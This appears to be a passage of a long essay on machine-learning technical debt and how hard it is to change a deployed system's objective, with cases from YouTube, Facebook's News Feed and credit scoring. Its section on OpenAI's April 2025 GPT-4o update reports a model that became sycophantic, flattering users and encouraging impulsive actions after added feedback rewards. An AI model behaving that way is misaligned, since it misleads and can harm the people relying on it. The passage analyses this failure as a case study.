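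With the penalty, each case the old model got right counts 1 + λ times. The total weight is 55 + 15λ for fraud and 45 + 30λ for legitimate payments. Once λ exceeds about 0.67, the legitimate total is larger and the new model labels the whole group legitimate. New errors fall from 30 to 15, but correct answers also fall, from 55 to 45.

The number of correct answers lost by switching the label varies between groups. If 51 of the 100 payments were fraudulent and 49 legitimate, switching would lose only two. When switching would avoid the same number of new errors in two groups, the label switches at a lower λ in the group that loses fewer correct answers. This may help explain why, in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little and later gains reduced it more.

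The method is therefore most useful when the company can say how much a new error costs. If a refund reviewer has learned to trust the model on certain payments, new errors may be costly for a few months. After that, a later version could use a lower λ.

### Searching an archive with a new embedding model

An embedding model outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a score. Each embedding represents an item such as an article or a photograph, and similar items have similar embeddings. Suppose the news site has stored embeddings for ten million old articles. When a reader opens a story, the site computes the story's embedding and recommends the old articles whose embeddings are closest to it.

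A new embedding model may judge similarity better than the old one and still produce embeddings that can't be compared with those in this archive. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the old model represents an article about floods as (1, 0). The new model has learned the same relationships between articles but rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, so it represents the article as (0, 1). Similarities between new embeddings are correct, but the usual measure of similarity between the article's old and new embeddings is zero, as if they represented unrelated articles.

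The simplest solution is to recompute the archive's embeddings. At 50 articles a second, ten million articles take a little over two days. Ten billion photographs at the same rate would take one machine more than six years, so the company would need many machines. Recomputing is impossible if the company has deleted the originals and kept only their embeddings.

Another solution is to learn a translation. The site runs both models on a sample of articles and finds the matrix W that minimises the sum of

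|W × new embedding − old embedding|².

In the flood example, W rotates the new embeddings back by 90 degrees. The site can then translate each one and search the old archive. It won't gain much from the new model, because the archived embeddings are no better than before. If the old model gave articles about Apple the company and apples the fruit the same embedding, no translation of new embeddings can separate them in the archive.

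The developers could instead train the new model to produce embeddings close to the old ones. This limits the new model too. Suppose the best positions for the two kinds of apple article are −1 and +1 on some scale, and the old model put both at 0. If training minimises

(z − 1)² + λz²

for the fruit articles, their position is z = 1 / (1 + λ), and the company articles end up at the opposite value. With λ = 0 the two kinds are 2 apart, and with λ = 1 they are 1 apart. If the site treats articles less than 1.5 apart as related, the compatible model will recommend recipes to readers of business news, while the unrestricted one will not.

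A company with a large archive can combine these methods. It could translate queries at first, recompute the embeddings of the most popular items, and then recompute the rest. Until it finished, the site would have to search both sets of embeddings and combine the results, even though a similarity of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from the other.

### Switching the old model off

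Once the known consumers have moved to the new model, the team can switch the old one off but keep it ready to restart. Deleting it right away would save storage but make a forgotten consumer much harder to repair. A job that runs once a year may not fail until months later, so the team should keep the old model, its code and a sample of its inputs for at least a year. The team also needs somebody who still knows how to run them.

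When a language model comes from an outside supplier, the supplier sets the deadline for replacing it. A supplier may offer a general model name, which points to whichever version it currently recommends, and dated names for particular versions. If the news site uses the general name, its prompts can start to produce different results even though the site has changed nothing. Using a dated name prevents this until the supplier retires that version.

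The notice period then determines whether the site can move in an orderly way. If the site has 60 prompts and each takes half a day to test and adjust for the new version, one engineer needs six working weeks. Three months' notice is enough if the work starts promptly, while two weeks' notice would require three engineers working on nothing else. Notice doesn't help much with a fine-tuned model if the site no longer has the training data to make a new one.

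Customers don't always switch even when they have a clear incentive. In one comment that Aljohani and Do collected, a developer planned to find out how to use OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo because it cost a tenth as much as the older davinci model, but had not yet done so. A single comment can't show how common this is, but it suggests why a supplier may need to set a firm end date for the old model as well as offer a better or cheaper replacement.

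A supplier can find its model's consumers more easily than the fraud team can, because every request comes from a customer's account and the supplier can write to all the accounts that still use an old version. But it can't see the people and programs behind each account, and those people may not know which model they depend on.

A supplier can also withdraw a model from its chat product while keeping it in the API, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This gives businesses that have built software around the model more time to replace it. Chat users lose access sooner unless they can set up another way to reach the model.

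### Whether "debt" is the right word

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that feedback loops and data dependencies are basic features of applied machine learning. They reject the implication of the word "debt" that a sufficiently careful team could eliminate these problems. In one of their examples, a prosecutor's office uses a model to prioritise cases, and this changes which witnesses are interviewed and which evidence is analysed. In their view, organisations should expect to keep adjusting such a system for as long as they use it.

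The argument is convincing for feedback loops. The prosecutor's office could remove the loop completely only by ignoring the model's predictions, which would make the model pointless. The argument is less convincing for some of the other mechanisms. The payments company can register the refunds rule or give the refunds team its own model, and a team can delete an obsolete calibration layer. These fixes remove specific problems, even if new ones appear later.

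Many companies borrow continuously and remain healthy, so the debt metaphor doesn't strictly require a debt-free state. In practice, it matters whether managers treat the work as a one-off clean-up or a regular expense. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) reports that Meta's engineers explicitly devote over 14% of code changes to improving existing code. Some of this work comes from individual engineers, some from regularly reserved time, and some from large projects to restructure complex code or delete dead code. The figure covers software in general and counts changes rather than hours, so it isn't an estimate of what machine-learning debt costs, but it does show that Meta treats maintenance as a permanent part of engineering.

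## Attempts to change the objective of a deployed system

YouTube and Facebook both changed the objectives of their recommendation systems, even though publishers, advertisers and millions of users had adapted to what those systems promoted. Such dependencies should make these objectives among the hardest to change, so the changes suggest that dependencies do not make an objective permanent. However, Facebook then took more than a year to correct one number in its new objective, although an employee had described the correction as easy.

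### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In 2011, YouTube's engineers were training its recommendation system to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply, but the engineers noticed that people often moved from one video to the next without finishing any. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives an example from Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director in charge. A user who wanted footage of a recent fight might click on a promising title and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then keep trying other videos, and the system counted each click as a success even when the video wasn't what the user wanted.

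Ranking by watch time instead of by clicks can change which video ranks first. Suppose the site shows two videos to 100 people each. The misleading one gets 30 clicks, but people leave after 20 seconds, so it gets 10 minutes of viewing. The honest one gets 10 clicks and people stay for five minutes, so it gets 50 minutes, five times as much viewing from a third of the clicks.

In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, YouTube gave creators about a week's notice that time watched would become the leading signal for recommendations, although clicks would still count. YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012, and views fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow told Business Insider that he wavered between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people as before were visiting the site and that they were watching for longer. Even if total watch time had only stayed level, a 20%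 fall in views would mean the average view lasted 25% longer.

The dependents who suffered most were outside the company. Creators earned advertising income from views, and some phoned Goodrow to say that YouTube must be broken. One had quit his job to make videos with misleading titles and said he could no longer pay his mortgage. A company would have to repair its own refunds program before going ahead with such a change, but YouTube could leave the creators to absorb the loss.

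Other creators tried to adapt. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, published that September, YouTube warned that some were shortening their videos to keep more viewers to the end, while others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. Neither tactic was reliable, because the system favoured videos that led to more viewing across the site, including later videos by other people.

YouTube kept its old search ranking for seven months after changing its recommendations. The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012) reported the search change on 12 October, a day after YouTube added fuller watch-time figures to the statistics it gives creators. Changing one part of the site at a time limited the damage the new objective could do, but recommendations and search had different objectives for those seven months.

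The whole change, including search, took more than a year and a half after Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011. The main obstacle seems to have been the company's attachment to its view count, until then its measure of success. Revenue was less of an obstacle than the fall in views suggests, because people who watch for longer see more ads, and YouTube could expect to earn more once creators had adjusted. The case is good evidence that a company can change an objective on which many outsiders depend, but weaker evidence about changes that would cost the company money. It also rests mostly on YouTube's own accounts of a success, which may leave out difficulties the engineers had.

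Watch time also proved to be a flawed objective, since people sometimes regret what they have watched. In a later account, Goodrow says that YouTube asks users in a survey to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't fill in the survey, so another model predicts the ratings they would have given. This brings the objective closer to what YouTube wants but adds a dependency, because an error in the ratings model can now affect recommendations across the whole site.

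YouTube has also changed its effective objective without giving up watch time. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories that come close to breaking its rules. It reports that people in the US then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. An earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that adding a rule on top of a model can greatly change what a system promotes without much reducing the original measure.

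### Facebook's new goal for the News Feed

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The change applied to the News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users see when they open Facebook. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed, which already used likes, comments and shares as signals, would now also predict which posts would start conversations, and would prioritise friends and family over publishers and businesses.

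Much of what is known about the change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. They add a motive that Facebook had said less about in public. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

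Facebook built the new metric, known internally as MSI, quickly. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the News Feed team chose the goal in November 2017 and had just over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some people's posts extra likes or comments, to estimate how much the extra responses encouraged them to post again. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested three versions on some users before the launch.

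On the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a "significant" comment 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. Before this adjustment, 200 likes would earn a post 200 points, and ten significant comments would earn it 300. To count as significant, a comment mainly had to contain at least about five different words, so ten people insulting one another could earn a post as many points as ten friends giving advice.

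The new goal worked at first by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Its effect on time spent is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook. MSI did not cause the reduction of 50 million hours a day reported in the same period, which came from changes Facebook had made in late 2017, partly to show fewer viral videos (Facebook, 2018).

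Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned they would. In the first half of 2018, traffic was 13% lower than in the previous six months at BuzzFeed, 46% lower at Breitbart, and 53% lower at Topix, a site for local news and discussion. This comparison can't establish that the News Feed caused all of the losses, but Topix's former chief executive said Facebook had been its main source of traffic.

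Facebook also found that a single objective did not suit every country. In April 2018 it discovered that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer effectively increased the number of visits. Staff had introduced the objective worldwide in about two months, and within another nine months it was open to regional changes. It is therefore hard to argue that the code or the number of dependents prevented changes to the objective.

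### Publishers and parties adapt

Some of those that depended on the News Feed changed what they produced, which created a feedback loop. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing far better than anything else his company published. His example was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously. An internal analysis that November found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments, and that the same was true for other publishers.

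Political parties told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said the incentives had trapped them in a cycle of negative campaigning. These are the parties' own explanations, and they may have found it easier to blame Facebook than to admit that they chose to attack their opponents. In a memo to staff, Facebook argued that political polarisation in the US began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it doesn't answer the narrower claim that scoring comments and reshares gave parties a reason to post more attacks.

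The feedback loop also left less data for testing a ranking that favored calmer posts, because political parties that had switched to attacks published fewer calm posts about policy. The news site had the same problem with plain headlines.

### Changes that had to protect the old metric

Facebook's integrity staff, whose job was to reduce harmful content, proposed several corrections. One was to weaken "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking that promoted a post if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, doing this for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two subjects in spring 2020.

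Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other content. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This requirement would make almost any metric hard to replace, because the replacement is judged by the old metric. Suppose a change cuts false content by 10% and lowers MSI by 2%. Someone who thinks MSI rewards the wrong interactions may see part of the 2% drop as a benefit, but under the launch rule all of it counts as a loss.

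Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, described in the disclosed documents, was an internal proposal to remove the downstream-share part of ranking for all content in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence, apart from the US. The team went beyond civic and health posts because the program that identified civic content missed much of it in those countries. The experiment was to run for a month with 1% of users in each of three test groups and 1% in a control group. The team would judge the results by the amount of inflammatory content and misinformation, but also by MSI and the number of sessions.

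Checking those measures was sensible, since a company has to know what a change will affect. The difficulty comes when a decline in one metric is enough to block the change. Zuckerberg's condition concerned engagement, and Stepanov's account of the meeting mentions no program that would break or team that couldn't adjust, so the obstacle in this case appears to have been a business priority. In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after the meeting, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president responsible for ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement measures had come to outweigh the benefits.

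### The weight of an angry reaction

A smaller correction shows the delay more clearly, because it concerned a single number. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced the weight that Facebook gave to the "angry" emoji:

| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. By July, employees were circulating a proposal to give several emoji reactions no more weight than a like, or none. One employee called it an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than automatically detecting toxic comments. The company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute because it would have meant treating some emotions as more valuable than others. Someone raised the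 idea again later that year, but the weights did not change.

The angry reaction's weight reached zero about 14 months after the July proposal, longer than the code change required. Part of the delay came from disagreement, since some employees pointed out that anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Public relations also contributed. Metz describes a July 2020 document that records a discussion with the communications department about whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

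After the weight fell to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change, despite the earlier fears about engagement. The rarity of angry reactions helps explain why activity held steady. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, according to a document from 2020, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have added up to about 2.1 billion points, only 3% of what likes contributed. They still mattered because they were concentrated on the worst posts. Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement.

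Some of Facebook's obstacles were technical. When its systems judged a post to be harmful, they could halve its ranking score. An average post scored a few hundred, so this usually pushed it well down the feed. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. The demotion rule assumed that scores would stay within a certain range, but nobody had enforced this. A hand-set threshold can fail in a similar way after a model is retrained. Staff believed they had changed the effective objective for harmful posts, but it remained the same for the ones that spread furthest.

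The system's complexity also made the effects of changes hard to foresee. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had not understood how its focus on engagement could backfire. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin likewise conclude from the documents that employees thought ranking too complex ever to get right. That complexity is a good reason for caution before changing a weight, but it explains less well why Facebook delayed changing the weight of the angry reaction, since by 2019 it had evidence of harm from leaving that weight alone.

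### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

Language models can also have objectives with several parts. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weights of the signals determine what the model learns, so adding a signal changes the objective.

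In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

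Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward signal scores a balanced answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.2 points. With only one new signal, the balanced answer still scores 0.1 higher overall. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals, and some of its changes were not reward signals, so the actual mechanism was certainly less tidy. But the example shows why testing each change alone could not have settled whether the combination was safe.

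OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. This was a poor check on the new objective, because if training relies too much on what people like in the moment, a trial that measures the same thing will tend to miss the problem.

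The reversal was very fast:

- The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday.
- By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Changing the system prompt was a way to shift the effective objective within hours, without retraining. Restoring the old model completely removed the new reward's influence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large user base doesn't prevent a quick reversal.

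However, a rollback is the easiest way to change an objective. OpenAI had been running the old model for the same users a few days earlier, so most programs and habits still suited it. After a year, people would have written prompts for the new version, and restoring the old one would have disrupted them again. OpenAI also still had to find a way to use feedback without encouraging flattery, which is harder than withdrawing a faulty update. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

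OpenAI later found the same model harder to remove than the update had been. It took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many people objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. People objected because they liked GPT-4o's manner and had grown used to it, not because software they had written would break, and their objections delayed its retirement by about six months.

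### Systems with more than one owner

The decision was much simpler for YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI because each controlled the system it wanted to change. A credit score is a statistical model that unusually many parties depend on. Lenders, insurers and investors all use it, and none of them can replace it alone. In October 2022, the US Federal Housing Finance Agency decided to replace the older FICO scores required by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy a large share of American mortgages. Three years later, lenders were still using the old scores. Both newer scores the agency had approved already existed when it made the decision, so the delay was not due to the time needed to develop a better model.

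Regulators can also force a company to delete a model, even if other systems depend on it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models developed with its users' photographs. However, deleting a model does not change any student models trained on its outputs.

### Cases that leave no record

The public record probably makes objectives look easier to change than they are. YouTube had a success to describe, OpenAI had to explain a failure its users had noticed, and the details of Facebook's delays became public only because an employee disclosed them. A team that drops a proposed objective because too much depends on the old one has no reason to announce it.

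The resulting bias could be large. Suppose 100 companies want to change an objective, 20 succeed and 80 give up. If half the successful companies publish an account and only one of the failures leaks, the record contains ten successes and one failure, an apparent success rate of 91% when the real one is 20%. Documented cases can therefore show that a change is possible and what got in the way in particular companies, but not how often attempts fail.

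They may also favour certain kinds of obstacle. Journalists are more likely to report a chief executive's refusal than a spreadsheet that nobody can trace, because the refusal makes a better news story. The table gives the main obstacle that the evidence supports in each case, but technical problems may have played a larger part than the record shows.

| Change | What depended on the old version | Who wanted the change | Time taken | Known cost | Main obstacle |
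|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: clicks to watch time | Creators' advertising income | Search and recommendation team | About a year, then seven months more for search | 20% fewer views in one day, lost income for some creators | Attachment to view counts |
| Facebook: launch of MSI | Publishers' traffic | Senior management | About two months | Lower traffic for many publishers, more negative political posts | No serious obstacle reported |
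| Facebook: weakening downstream MSI | Engagement, parties' and publishers' posting strategies | Integrity staff | Civic and health posts in spring 2020, wider tests for political posts in 2021 | Possible loss of engagement | Management's wish to protect MSI |
| Facebook: angry reaction to zero | Ranking of posts that provoked anger | Integrity staff and data scientists | About 14 months from the July 2019 proposal | No measured loss of user activity | Reluctance to rank emotions |
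| OpenAI: withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | Few lasting habits, since the update was days old | OpenAI, after the release | About four days from full release | About a day of careful work to restore the old model | Tests that had missed the fault |

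## Does this debt make a deployed objective effectively fixed?

Documented changes such as YouTube's and Facebook's can't rule out that technical debt sometimes fixes an objective. The argument that it does so runs as follows:

1. Changing a model's objective changes its outputs.
2. Other programs, models and people rely on those outputs, and the model's owner knows about only some of them.
3. The cost of a change grows with the number of these dependents.
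4. The people who would pay for the change are not the people who would gain from it.
5. So nobody makes the change.

Sculley and colleagues support much of the argument that this debt effectively fixes a deployed objective. They write that undeclared consumers can "radically increase the cost and difficulty" of changing a model, even when the change is an improvement. They also describe how a general-purpose learning package can obstruct changes more directly. A team has to write a lot of code to fit its system around the package, which may make trying an alternative too expensive. If the package makes the objective function hard to adjust, the team may be stuck with an objective that doesn't quite suit its purpose. But they never say that objectives become permanent, and they suggest putting packages behind a common interface so that most of the surrounding code can stay the same when the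 package changes.

### Do new outputs break the dependents?

A new objective nearly always changes a model's outputs, but so does ordinary retraining, even when only the random seed differs. If a model is retrained every night, the programs that use its outputs have already handled a lot of variation. A program that couldn't tolerate any change in its inputs would probably have failed long before anyone proposed a new objective.

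Retraining a model doesn't test whether the programs that use its scores would still work if the scores meant something else. Suppose a news site's model scores each headline by the chance that a reader will click it. One program shows the ten headlines with the highest scores, and another multiplies each score by the income from a click to forecast revenue. If the score becomes the chance of a thirty-second read, the first program keeps working, although it picks different headlines. The second produces a wrong forecast every day, even though it worked through years of retraining on clicks.

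A new model has no dependents, and a model whose owner restricts access from the start may never have many unknown ones. The argument that this debt makes an objective effectively fixed therefore applies to old, widely shared models, and nobody has good figures on how many of these exist.

### When a change pays for itself

A high cost can't fix an objective if the gain is higher still. Changing it pays when

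yearly gain × years of use

is greater than

retraining cost + known dependents × cost of adapting each + unknown dependents × chance that each fails × loss from a failure.

Suppose the news site wants to switch from clicks to reading time. In millions of dollars, retraining costs 0.2. The site knows of 20 dependents, which cost 0.05 each to adapt. Another 10 are unknown, and each has a 30% chance of failing and causing a loss of 0.5. The total is

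0.2 + 20 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.7.

If the new objective brings in 1 unit a year, the change pays for itself in 2.7 years. Retraining is only 7% of the cost, while the unknown dependents account for more than half.

Suppose the site first spends 0.3 on finding the unknown dependents and then adapts all ten at 0.05 each. The total falls to 2.0, and the payback time falls to 2.0 years. Each dependent the search finds replaces an expected loss of 0.15 with an adaptation that costs 0.05, so the search breaks even if it finds three of the ten.

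A change that is worth making now may not be worth making after a delay. Suppose the site would use the new objective for five years, for a total gain of 5, and the old model acquires four known and two unknown dependents every year. Without a search, the cost of changing starts at 2.7 and rises by 0.5 a year, so it reaches 5 after 4.6 years and cancels the gain. The change remains technically possible, but the site can lose the reason to make it by putting it off, without anyone deciding against it.

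But the gain may grow too, because a model with more dependents usually influences more decisions. If the yearly gain in this example also rose by 0.1 each year, the five-year total would rise by 0.5 for every year of delay. That would match the rise in cost, so the change would remain worthwhile however long the site waited.

An average loss of 0.5 can also hide a small risk of a much larger loss. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. If one unknown dependent had a 1% chance of causing a loss that large, the expected cost of the change would rise by 4.65, more than all the other costs combined. A cautious manager might refuse to make the change unless this risk could be ruled out. But Knight's loss came from old code that nobody had removed, so leaving a system alone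 is also risky. A small trial with a limit on the number of actions would cap the loss, so it is a better response to this risk than never changing anything.

### Who pays and who gains

When some people gain from a change and others bear its costs, the result can be too much change as well as too little. In the same example, the team that owns the model bears the 0.2 cost of retraining, and everyone else bears the other 2.5. If the gain counts towards the owning team's targets, the team may change its objective too readily. It would go ahead for a total gain of 0.3, even though the company as a whole would lose 2.4. YouTube was in a similar position when it moved to watch time, because it could leave creators to absorb much of the cost.

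The split prevents a change when the people who would bear its burden can refuse it. If the owners of all 20 known dependents have to agree, and each is 95% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all 20 agree is only 36%. Unknown dependents add to the damage from a change, but nobody asks their owners for approval. Those owners can still stop a change if they turn up early enough, as some did when Google's engineers tried to alter shared code.

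Inside one company, a senior manager can usually resolve the disagreement. Over three years the new objective brings in 3.0 and costs 2.7, so the manager can order the change, or use part of the gain to pay the other teams for their work. Separate companies could agree on similar payments, but each would have reason to hold out for a larger share. The long delay in replacing the credit scores used for American mortgages is closer to the case of separate companies.

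The conclusion that nobody makes the change therefore follows only if the change isn't worthwhile for anyone with the authority to make it, or if too many parties can block it.

### Keeping the old outputs for those who need them

A company can change the objective behind its own main decisions and keep running the old model for other systems that depend on its outputs. The Weather Service did something similar when it kept the Eta model running for its old forecast equations. The news site could choose its front page by reading time and keep the click model running for the 30 other programs.

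Suppose the old model costs $100,000 a year to run. Half the gain of $1 million a year comes from the front page, and the other half would come only if the other programs adopted the new objective too. The table compares the options in millions of dollars.

| Option | Initial cost | Net gain per year | Total after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change everything without a search | 2.7 | 1.0 | −1.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
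| Find the unknown dependents, then change everything | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Change only the front page | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Changing only the front page is the best option for anyone who looks less than three years ahead. A year later, changing the rest would cost another 1.8 and add 0.6 a year, so it would again take three years to pay off. A manager whose bonus depends on annual results could postpone it every year. The front page would have a new objective, but the email newsletter and phone alerts might keep promoting clicks indefinitely.

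This kind of coupling makes the old outputs harder to change than the objective of the system as a whole. That helps a company that mainly wants to change one important decision, but if the old objective does harm, the harm continues wherever programs still use the old scores.

### Drift in the effective objective

A written objective can also stay the same while the system starts to promote something else. De Unánue and Sobrino note that a learning algorithm minimises a single loss, whereas the system around it must serve several aims, such as accuracy, fairness, stability and low cost. People resolve conflicts between these aims through choices outside the loss function, and those choices can change without any change to the model.

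Suppose the news site publishes 300 stories a day, has 30 places on its front page, and fills them with the newest stories that score above 0.020. At first only 30 stories a day clear the threshold, so predicted clicks determine what readers see. Over the years, writers learn what kind of headline scores well, until 240 stories a day clear the threshold. The click model now excludes only 60 stories, and the site shows the newest 30 of the other 240. The model still predicts clicks accurately, and nobody has edited its objective or the threshold, but the site now chooses front-page stories mainly by how new they are.

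A change in resources can have the same effect. De Unánue and Sobrino stress that an organisation can act on only a limited number of cases, and regard the choice of that number as political. Suppose a prosecutor's office ranks cases by the predicted chance of a conviction and pursues the top 100. The first 20 are mostly shoplifting cases with video evidence, and most of the assaults rank lower. If budget cuts reduce the number to 20, the office largely stops prosecuting assaults, even though the model and its objective are the same.

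Drift is a good reason to doubt that an entangled system will keep pursuing its original goal, but it doesn't make the system easier to steer. Even preserving an effective objective can take regular work, since the news site would have to keep raising its threshold just to continue promoting clicks. De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that the people responsible for a system should keep revisiting its objectives, because an audit before launch examines the system at only one moment.

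De Unánue and Sobrino also advise organisations to compare a new model with their current practice, and report that many resist describing that practice because it is embarrassing. Drift makes the description more important. If the news site has drifted away from promoting clicks but assumes that it still promotes them, it will overestimate how many clicks it would lose by switching to reading time. De Unánue and Sobrino draw on long experience of public-sector projects, but they don't measure how far or how quickly such systems drift.

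### Harmful changes cost more too

Technical debt makes every change to an objective more expensive, including harmful ones. A company that wants its money back within three years will reject any change with a predicted yearly gain of less than a third of its cost. Some of the rejected changes would have been small improvements, and others would have done harm despite a small predicted gain.

This protection is unreliable, partly because it depends on who estimates the cost. A team that ignores unknown dependents puts the cost at 1.2 and accepts any proposal worth more than 0.4 a year. A more careful team counts the full 2.7. Hidden debt therefore discourages careful teams more than careless ones. It also doesn't protect against drift, which happens without anyone's approval.

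Debt also makes mistakes harder to undo. A harmful objective in use for five years may have as many dependents as a good one, and removing it takes just as much work.

### Why depended-on parts persist

Biology offers a more general explanation for why some parts of a system rarely change. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, uses the term "generative entrenchment" for how much the rest of a system depends on one of its parts. Evolution tends to conserve the most entrenched parts because changing them disrupts so much else. Suppose a mutation has a 10% chance of fatally disrupting each process that depends on a gene. The organism survives 90% of the time if one process depends on the gene, 12% if 20 do, and 0.5% if 50 do.

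*Generative entrenchment and an evolutionary developmental biology for culture* (Wimsatt, 2006) extends the idea to human learning. People acquire many skills in sequence, with later ones depending on earlier ones, which lets them build up a rich culture. Dependence is also useful in production systems. Thirty programs rely on the click score because it saved their developers work, and a company that prevented all such dependence would lose that benefit.

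Entrenchment is only a tendency. A company can change a model and 20 systems that depend on it on the same night, or run the old and new versions together until everything works, whereas an organism has to survive every mutation along the way. The comparison with evolution fits best when no one has authority over all the parts of the system.

Biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows why it matters whether parts are changed one at a time. The modeled system has N parts, each with two possible versions. Each part's contribution to overall performance depends on its own version and those of K other parts, and the model assigns these contributions at random. If K is zero, improving each part separately leads to the best possible system. If K is N − 1, changing any part gives the whole system a new, random level of performance.

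In that second case, a system is at a dead end if it performs better than all N alternatives that are one change away. Each of these N + 1 systems is equally likely to be the best, so the chance of a dead end is 1 / (N + 1). With ten parts, about 93 of the 1,024 possible combinations are dead ends. The airport forecast's improvement deadlock is an example with two parts.

Coordinated changes remove most of these dead ends. If engineers may change either one part or two parts together, they can reach 55 alternatives from each system, and the expected number of dead ends falls from 93 to 18. However, they may have to test all 55 alternatives instead of ten.

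A new objective can get a system out of a dead end because it changes what counts as better performance. If the old and new measures were unrelated, the current ten-part system would have only a 1 in 11 chance of also being at a dead end under the new measure. Real objectives overlap, so the chance would usually be higher. But a company gets no benefit from a new objective if it refuses every change that lowers the old metric, because at a dead end any single change lowers it. Facebook came close to this when it required that changes to its ranking not materially reduce MSI.

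In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) analysed a simplified version of another model that Kauffman helped develop. In this model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost. Each attempt at improvement picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and the components it affects, d components in all. The change goes ahead only if their combined cost falls.

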